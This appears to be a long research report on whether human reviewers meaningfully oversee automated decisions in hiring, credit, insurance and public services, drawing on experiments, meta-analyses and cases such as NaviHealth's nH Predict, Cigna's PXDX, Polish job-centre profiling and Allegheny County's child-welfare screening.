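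People who follow little of a tool's advice can still absorb its bias. Suppose a tool recommends the man in 70 of 100 pairs, and a manager follows it half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. On average, she will choose 60 men. Her overrides reduce the bias but don't remove it, because she doesn't target the recommendations distorted by gender.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with some of them. Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees believed they were better than a system at judging individual circumstances and soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in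 an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

The interviewees were confident in their own judgement, yet their choices were no better than random. However, the experiment gave them little chance to use the skills they trusted. They couldn't meet the applicants or read their CVs, and had only six coarse facts about people who were adding up numbers or repaying a loan in a game. Years of experience in hiring may not help someone predict who is quick at sums. The professionals' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since those who said they had relied on the system were no more likely than the others to have followed it.

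The experiment also tested only individual decision-makers who received advice, which is how many employers use such tools. Each professional saw 12 pairs, too few to reveal a pattern of discrimination, and nobody was assigned to check results across all the decisions. The results therefore don't show whether an analyst who compared months of outcomes would catch discrimination.

### What hundreds of experiments find on average

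Single experiments can mislead, so researchers pool them in a meta-analysis, which converts each result to a common scale. The scale is often Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments with people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

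Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text and other content. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it, but only about 36% of results from the better performer working alone.

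The two comparisons suit different decisions. An employer that gives managers a tool for the first time should compare managers using the tool with managers alone, and can expect an improvement on average. A lawmaker who wants to add a reviewer to a system that already decides by itself should compare the system and reviewer together with the system alone. Those results are much less encouraging if the system alone was better than the reviewer alone.

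*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the 2024 results vary with the relative skill of people and the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). The average of −0.23 combines a large benefit in some tasks with a larger loss in others.

In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes, doctors mostly did not use the better answers available from GPT-4. Doctors with access to the model had a median score of 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%.

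For hiring scores and credit scores, the 2024 meta-analysis is the better guide, because the newer one excludes simple predictive models. In the newer one, only 171 results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. AI agents found its papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied enormously and mixed accuracy with speed and creative quality, so neither meta-analysis's average can predict how well a particular agency's reviewers will do. Still, two largely separate bodies of research support the same finding, so it is unlikely to be the result of a few badly designed studies.

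### A job portal where combining the two helped

A study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, had a more encouraging result. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy, usually 15 to 25 for each job. Since 2023, a system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 to see which approach treated men and women most equally.

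Their measure resembles New York's impact ratio, but always divides the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The system alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top matches automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, choosing from it | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, searching afterwards | 0.88 |
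| Recruiters who checked the list, all choices together | 0.85 |

Recruiters corrected part of the system's imbalance when they chose from its list, and corrected more of it when they ran their own searches afterwards. Women's share also rose as recruiters looked more closely. Among recruiters who checked the list, the ratio was 0.73 for the candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened, and 0.85 for those they contacted.

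Recruiters did this even though Jobindex had removed names, photos and stated gender from the search results. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the system learned its bias from recruiters' older decisions, made when those details were still visible. It isn't clear how the recruiters corrected the bias, though they may have been trying, consciously or not, to contact a more diverse group.

The evidence that recruiters and the system together beat recruiters alone is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improve on the system. Recruiters chose when to check the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job looked, so the jobs where they checked it may have differed from the start from the jobs where they didn't. The ratio also compares all the men and women with CVs online, not just those qualified for the job, so a batch of vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters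 treated every electrician equally. The paper gives the gap between the two approaches as 0.063, but the averages it reports, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041.

The study measures gender balance, and a balanced list could still leave out the best candidate. Kaya and Bogers found that jobs with more balanced lists had, if anything, a very slightly higher rate of positive replies from candidates. That makes a serious trade-off between balance and quality unlikely, but most candidates never replied, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. Kaya also works for Jobindex. A randomised trial, in which chance decided when recruiters saw the list, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

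### Why some reviewers help

The reviewer's skill relative to the system's explains much of whether review helps, but it matters most whether she is better in the cases where they disagree. She can be worse on average and still help if she overrides only when she has a good reason. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which a subset of judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. Those judges seem to have made good use of additional information, since adding it to a model made their decisions easier to predict but made the weaker judges' decisions harder to predict.

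The experiments in which reviewers failed fit this pattern too. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment saw only short profiles, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same facts as the system. Both groups could disagree with the recommendation, but they had little basis for judging when they should. A manager who reads only the summary that a hiring tool used to calculate its score is in a similar position. If she phones a referee or learns that a gap in employment was due to illness, she has information that the tool lacked.

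Reviewers also seem to do better when they can do more than accept or reject an output. Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the list, and their most balanced choices came from those later searches. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They caution that this is only an association, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. But it makes sense that a person who contributes something of her own adds more than one who only checks the system's work, particularly if the system is better at the task.

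Reviewers' effort makes a difference when the information they have can reveal an error. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of software that shortlists job applicants, how thoroughly people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. The Danish recruiters' closer attention to some CVs suggests the same. But the students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not have discovered facts that weren't in the profiles, however hard they tried.

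The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. But the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see exactly how the generic system graded gender and nationality, and they followed it as often as the fair one. A reviewer who learns from an explanation that a recommendation depends on gender may still accept it, especially if she thinks her employer would approve.

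A reviewer with the right information may still do harm by acting on it too readily. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used a computer simulation of clinicians working with AI to test what happens when software hides the AI's less reliable outputs and the clinician decides those cases alone. This helped when the clinician was the better judge and made things worse when the AI was, so handing doubtful cases to a person is useful only if the person would judge those cases better than the system.

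In most of these experiments the researchers, unlike deployers, know the right answer, so they can count how many errors reviewers caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that much of the research depends on knowing the outcome. An employer can find out whether the people it hired do well, but it rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so although it can easily count its managers' overrides, it will struggle to tell which of them were mistakes.

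## What happens to human override in working organisations?

Participants in an experiment risk little by rejecting a system's advice, but an employee who does so may have to justify the decision to a manager, fall behind on other cases or miss a performance target. Records from insurers and public agencies suggest that these pressures often determine whether staff use their formal power to override the system.

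The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected examples of the problem. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Five concern the technology or what people can add to it in general, and experiments provide better evidence on those. The other seven concern the conditions in which reviewers work.

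| What a reviewer needs | What organisations wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| Suitable aims | Reviewers will try to protect the people affected |
| Time and attention | Reviewers will be able to do the task |
| Authority | Reviewers are free to overrule the system and have a practical way to do it |
| Information | Reviewers know when to step in, explanations will help them, and the system will hand them the unusual cases |

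The EDPS took its examples from other people's research and reporting, so they illustrate these problems without showing how common they are.

### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

In 2019 Frances Walter, who was 85 and lived alone, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes recorded extreme pain and said that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, found that a doctor had cited that estimate two days before the denial. The doctor, a medical director at NaviHealth, the company behind the algorithm, asserted that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage, but a federal judge later disagreed.

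Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. The government pays the insurers that run these plans a set amount per member, so they save money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner. nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of six million, and predicts a discharge date. Several former NaviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand what patients would need. They objected to how managers used the predicted date after UnitedHealth Group, the owner of the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

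Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, ran the algorithm and gathered each patient's records. They then either pressed for more care or recommended ending payment, and one of the company's doctors made the final decision. NaviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted date, which meant payment would end on schedule unless somebody intervened.

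Internal documents show that NaviHealth also measured how closely case managers kept to the predictions. In 2022, the combined length of stay for each case manager's patients was supposed to be within 3% of the predicted total, and in 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients and one needed five extra days, the other nine would have to stay about four fewer days between them to meet the 2023 target.

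A target this tight would be hard to meet even if the algorithm were right on average. Suppose a case manager has 40 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, and real stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. By chance alone, their total stay would exceed the 3% limit about a third of the time and the 1% limit about 45% of the time. The 2023 target did count "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. Counting them would have made the target easier to meet, but it would also have improved a case manager's figures when a patient relapsed.

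Former case managers said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. NaviHealth fired one of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, for missing goals that included length of stay and for filing paperwork late. She said her caseload had made her fall behind. Another case manager, who normally had 27 patients, had 40 in one week and said it was impossible to process them all properly.

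Those who did ask for more time said they were usually refused. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained that company doctors had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although staff had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it trained its doctors to read all the documents and was unaware of the complaints.

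The company also trained case managers to respond to nursing homes that objected to a discharge. In one training document, it told them to point out that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people across the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A NaviHealth spokesperson said this was meant to elicit evidence. It is a fair question, but the people best placed to answer it included the case managers, who had a target to meet.

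UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors made all adverse decisions and based them on Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth added that the 1% target was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

Even if a doctor made every denial, which may well be true, the algorithm could still have had considerable influence. The doctors relied on case managers to assemble the records and argue for longer stays, and the target gave case managers a reason not to argue. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of its effects is weaker because it comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. NaviHealth has published no study of the algorithm's accuracy, and Ross and Herman don't say how many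 patients stayed beyond their predicted dates.

The predictions also had a weakness that case managers could not correct one patient at a time. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that how long patients stay depends partly on whether they can afford to remain and whether they have family to help them. An algorithm trained on past stays can therefore recommend that poorer patients leave early because earlier poor patients did.

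### What the Senate inquiry added

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into Medicare Advantage denials in May 2023 and obtained over 280,000 pages from three insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, concentrates on an earlier decision, whether to approve a patient's admission to a nursing home or rehabilitation facility. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing homes alone, the denial rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which NaviHealth managed the requests.

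The rise coincided with NaviHealth's arrival, but that doesn't prove nH Predict caused it. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions, and that a company presentation that seemed to suggest otherwise was mistaken. The subcommittee cites STAT's reporting for the length-of-stay targets, which it did not find independently.

Its most useful evidence on override concerns a different tool, an automated model for sorting requests. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that the model had made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because staff using the model had found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The model may have made reviewers more accurate, or it may have directed their attention towards reasons to refuse. To tell which, the company would have needed to check whether the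 new denials were correct and whether reviewers were now missing reasons to approve.

The subcommittee recommended that the federal agency that runs Medicare require insurers to adopt rules against undue influence by predictive tools. Since 2024 the agency has told insurers that they cannot end nursing-home care based only on a predicted length of stay, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. But Walter's insurer could have claimed to meet that standard, because a doctor did assess her. The subcommittee acknowledged that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in computer code or regulatory filings.

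An employer can remove such pressure quickly. NaviHealth had long barred its frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. Staff had to send those requests to the company's doctors, who, according to two employees, usually refused them. In November 2023, Ross and Herman report, managers abruptly told staff to use more of their own judgement, and staff could now approve requests that they had been forbidden to approve a week earlier. The company attributed the change to an internal review rather than to growing federal scrutiny.

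### Doctors with 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, another large US insurer, also had doctors sign its denials. Its system, PXDX, checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees told the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which investigated the system together, that doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

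Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used its PXDX claim-review system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor alone denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

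Cigna had a financial reason to keep reviews this short. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list and estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than a proper review would have cost, so Cigna could profit from these denials only if its doctors didn't really review them.

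Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, defended it on similar grounds, saying that PXDX identified unnecessary or even harmful care and that checking each claim by hand would add administrative expense to medicine. His argument would be stronger if the list were nearly always right. Using PXDX, Cigna called a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, medically unnecessary, although his file showed that the test had found the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected.

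Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care because of it, since the reviews came after treatment. It also denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain what they did instead. The news organisations couldn't establish how many claims PXDX approved, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share it denied or how many denials were wrong.

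Cigna's doctors could already approve any claim and were qualified to judge it, so more authority would not have helped them catch errors. They lacked the time to find out which claims deserved approval, and their employer tracked how fast they worked.

### Polish clerks and German bankers

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, about 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as a disability or an addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. The score was based on 24 pieces of information, some from an interview in which the clerk had to fit each answer into a fixed list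 of options.

Clerks could reject the computer's result, but according to early statistics they did so in just under one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says the two main reasons were that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that clerks had little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

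The clerks' fear made sense given how the government had justified the system. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how policymakers presented the scores as objective and the officials' own assessments as subjective. A clerk who changed a profile was replacing an official measurement with the kind of judgement the reform was supposed to reduce. If she accepted a wrong score, she had still followed the procedure.

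Clerks deferred to the profiling tool despite widespread dissatisfaction with it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. *How context matters* (2025) points out that much of the earlier research on oversight concentrated on cognitive limitations. But a warning about automation bias would have done little for a clerk who already doubted the score and was afraid to change it.

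The override rate probably understates how much the clerks influenced the results. HIIG reports that while many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. A clerk could do this without a recorded override by choosing the interview answers that produced the profile she wanted. This might help a deserving person, but it leaves no record of the disagreement, so the ministry would not learn about the fault in its scoring rules. It also makes the outcome depend on which clerk the person sees.

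Banks in Germany give only some staff the authority to override automated credit decisions. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Customer-facing staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide green or red cases. The analysts have expertise and study each yellow case individually.

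This is a sensible way to use scarce experts if the system can identify the doubtful cases. The EDPS lists that as a mistaken assumption, since software may fail to flag an unusual case. For example, people on parental leave may look like bad risks because their income has temporarily fallen. One bank adviser recalled a couple he would never have thought could get a mortgage, until a colleague agreed to process their application manually. They got this chance because a member of staff noticed their situation and asked. Applicants wrongly given a red light with high confidence may never reach anyone who is allowed to change it.

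### A suspicious file with no reasons attached

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why an application had a high score. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk.

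An official who knew that nationality had raised a score could have discounted the score or complained. The Dutch officials knew only that the system had flagged the file as suspicious. This was arguably worse than knowing nothing, because it gave them a reason to look for faults but no way to test whether the suspicion was justified. New York's child-protection reviewers, by contrast, never see the scores used to select their cases.

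Careful review of each file would not have removed the discrimination, because the model affected whose files the officials opened. Suppose Dutch citizens and foreigners each submit 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain a mistake. If officials check 2% of the Dutch citizens' applications and 20% of the foreigners', they will find ten mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second, even if they judge every file correctly. The tenfold difference might seem to confirm that foreigners are riskier.

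Parents faced severe consequences because the authority often demanded the entire benefit back over a minor error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. This harshness came from how officials and courts interpreted the law, so a better explanation of the score would not have changed it. Explanations also have limits, as the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers showed. But without the reasons for a score, even a conscientious official with plenty of time cannot tell a justified suspicion from a prejudiced one.

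### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the police were deferring to the system. A more informative measure is whether staff override a system more often when it is wrong, and a technical fault in Pennsylvania allowed researchers to find out.

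Since 2016, staff who screen calls about suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will later be removed from home. The score helps them decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a fault miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so the score shown was sometimes too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did.

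The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case.

This is some of the best evidence that override can work outside a laboratory, because the screeners were making real decisions and nobody had warned them to expect errors. However, a score was "wrong" in this study if it differed from the one the model should have displayed, and that intended score could also be mistaken about the child. The study therefore shows that screeners could detect a malfunction, but it is less clear how well they would detect a flaw in the model's design, which would affect the intended scores too.

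A later study suggests that the screeners also corrected for some of those flaws. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. With the screeners' decisions, it was 9%. The screeners said in interviews that they considered each family's whole situation and allowed for factors the algorithm couldn't take into account. The smaller gap shows that their discretion had a substantial effect, though it doesn't guarantee that they chose the right families to investigate.

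Allegheny's screeners and Poland's clerks both worked under supervision and had the formal power to disagree with the computer. The screeners had fresh information about each case that the score did not include, while the clerks had little beyond the answers they had just typed in. Managers in some Polish offices had also told clerks never to use that power.

### Judges who overrode unevenly

Judges are more independent than any of these employees. Nobody can fire them for missing a target, and they can usually depart from a risk score by giving a reason. If authority were all reviewers needed, judges should be among the best at correcting algorithms.

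In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. The default for people with a low or moderate score became release without a cash payment, but judges could override it. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. The Black defendants were therefore less likely to be released without payment, even though the default was the same for both groups.

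The disparity partly reflected where defendants lived, because judges in some counties followed the new default more than judges in others. A policy can therefore widen a racial gap across a state even if each judge treats the two groups the same, although Albright also found differences within individual judges' decisions. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) also studied Kentucky and found that the scores changed judges' decisions at first, but the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

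Some overrides that look like errors may reflect aims the score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges receive a score predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend. Young people tend to score as high risk because they reoffend more often, but judges frequently gave them lighter sentences than the score implied. A judge might reasonably think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Researchers who count only reoffending will record her leniency as a mistake.

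Even so, most judges do not seem to override well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions and found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% outperformed it. Giving reviewers more power is therefore unlikely to fix oversight unless the organisation also finds out which of them override well.

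### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer approves a bad decision, the organisation can say that a person made it. The EDPS warns that reviewers can become scapegoats, and compares them with pilots. Investigators who attribute a crash to "pilot error" may overlook poor training, confusing instruments or pressure from the airline. Similarly, a reviewer who signs the letter communicating an automated decision can be blamed for it, although other people chose the software, the caseload and the target.

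The objection to blaming the reviewer is that it can harm the public as well as being unfair to her. If the organisation can satisfy critics by disciplining or retraining one person, it has less reason to repair the system, and the next reviewer will face the same conditions. A reviewer without real power may then be worse for the public than no reviewer, because without her the organisation would have to defend the system.

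NaviHealth's case managers were in a similar position. When payment ended, families screamed at Lynch, who told them she was only a messenger and a doctor had made the decision. Her employer gave reporters the same answer. But the doctors relied on files that case managers had prepared under the 1% target, so each group could blame the other, and neither had set the target.

These reasons do not excuse every reviewer. A doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials without opening a file has a professional duty to object, and far more standing to do so than a Polish clerk with a heavy caseload. The evidence that reviewers are scapegoated is also weaker than the evidence that overrides go unused. The EDPS argues mainly by analogy with aviation and industrial control rooms, and does not measure how often organisations punish reviewers for a system's errors.

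The clearest example comes from outside this field. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators criticised both her inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it, but prosecutors charged only the driver. She was clearly at fault, yet Uber had asked her to watch for rare failures hour after hour, a task people are known to do badly.

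The EDPS recommends that after a failure, organisations investigate the conditions of review before blaming the reviewer. If a patient's nursing-home stay was wrongly ended, that would mean asking how many patients the case manager had, what the doctor read, and what would have happened to either of them if they had let the patient stay.

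## Can a person get an automated decision reversed or compensated?

Frances Walter, the Wisconsin patient whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home on day 17, eventually won her case. But a federal judge took more than a year to rule that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care, and by then she had spent her savings, Ross and Herman reported. Most people harmed by an automated decision get less far, and some drop out at every step. They have to learn that software was involved, find out why it went against them and ask for a review. If that fails, they can complain to a regulator or sue.

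### Finding out that software was involved

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. According to *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* in the Financial Express, one rejection arrived at about that hour on a weekend, and he concluded no person could have read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

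His suspicion was reasonable, but an email sent at night doesn't prove that software made the decision, since a manager might have made it that afternoon. Applicants rarely have better evidence. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports experts' view that few people have sued over AI hiring tools because many don't know that employers use them.

One applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, found firmer evidence by resubmitting a rejected application with a later birth date and getting an interview. The EEOC, the federal job-discrimination agency, sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000, or roughly $1,800 for each of the 200 or so people rejected. The test worked because the alleged rule was a fixed age cutoff. If a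 tool weighs dozens of characteristics and only moves older applicants down a ranking, comparing two applications probably won't reveal the effect of age.

### Obtaining reasons: the Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam to demand explanations under the GDPR. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated and Article 22 did not apply.

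The Amsterdam District Court accepted in March 2021 that Uber's employees were meaningfully involved in the decisions to close drivers' accounts, but the Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that Uber had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and it told the court too little about the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

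The appeal court was right to expect this evidence from Uber, because drivers can't know how the company's reviewers reached a decision. Uber can produce records of what the reviewers read and how often they disagreed with the software.

The Ola case mainly concerned deductions from drivers' pay and the scores Ola kept on drivers, including one for the probability of fraud. The courts found that software had made some of the deductions without human involvement. The Court of Appeal ordered Ola to explain how it used the scores and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the main factors.

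The drivers won information, which does not itself restore an account or lost earnings. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not fully complied in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalties for the delay. Penalties that large give a company good reason to answer, but the drivers had the backing of a union and a campaign group through years of litigation, and few people who lose an account or a job have that support.

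### Appeals that usually succeed and denials that nobody appeals

The best figures on review by request come from Medicare Advantage, the type of private plan that Walter had. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve treatment before paying for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

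Out of every 1,000 denials, then, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 to a reversal. The other 907 stood.

People often read a success rate of 80% as if it meant that 80% of all denials were wrong. It can't tell us that, because nobody has checked the denials that patients didn't appeal. Let *a* be the share of denials appealed, *s* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error, and every failed one was rightly refused, the error rate for all denials is

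*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

The first part is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. The second is unknown:

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*) | Error rate for all denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 80.7% |

The last row is unlikely, since patients and doctors presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. But some of the strongest cases may involve people who are too ill to appeal or who have nobody to appeal for them.

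If *u*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, is above about 10.5%, appeals leave most errors uncorrected, because the wrong denials that nobody appealed outnumber those that insurers reversed. If *u* were 20%, about 726,000 wrong denials would have stood in 2024, compared with roughly 380,000 reversals.

Some reversals don't correct an error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor supplied later. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to grant appeals. If they reject one, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), being overruled hurts the plan's official quality rating.

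That analysis draws on reports by the health department's inspector general about care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing home | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
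| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals of nursing-home denials were more than twice as likely to succeed as appeals of long-term hospital denials, but the share of all denials that insurers reversed was only slightly higher for nursing homes because fewer patients appealed. The nursing-home figures cover 19 insurers with about 86% of all members, but only for June 2024, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials for requests that NaviHealth handled.

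Patients who win an appeal have still waited longer for care. The initial denials delayed care by five or six days on average, and patients often paid a daily charge for their hospital bed during the delay.

Newer figures are less useful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent denials that patients appealed. This may not be a fall from the earlier 80.7%, which covered all insurers and included urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they receive, so nobody can work out what share of all denials they reversed.

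The 2025 data suggest that insurers reverse more denials when outside review is automatic. Insurers reversed only 47% of appealed denials in privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans people buy on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither market automatically sends rejected appeals to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may take a first appeal more seriously when they know someone else will check their answer. The three markets also cover different patients and treatments, which may explain some of the difference.

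These figures show how well appeals work. They don't separate the denials that software influenced from other denials, so they can't show whether algorithms have made denials less accurate.

### Complaining to a regulator

A complaint costs little, and a regulator can look for a pattern no single complainant could see. But regulators choose which cases to pursue. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC had brought no lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI, even before President Trump told it in April 2025 to stop enforcing the law on disparate impact. (The alleged rule at iTutorGroup was a fixed age limit, which does not require AI.) Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC did support Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted.

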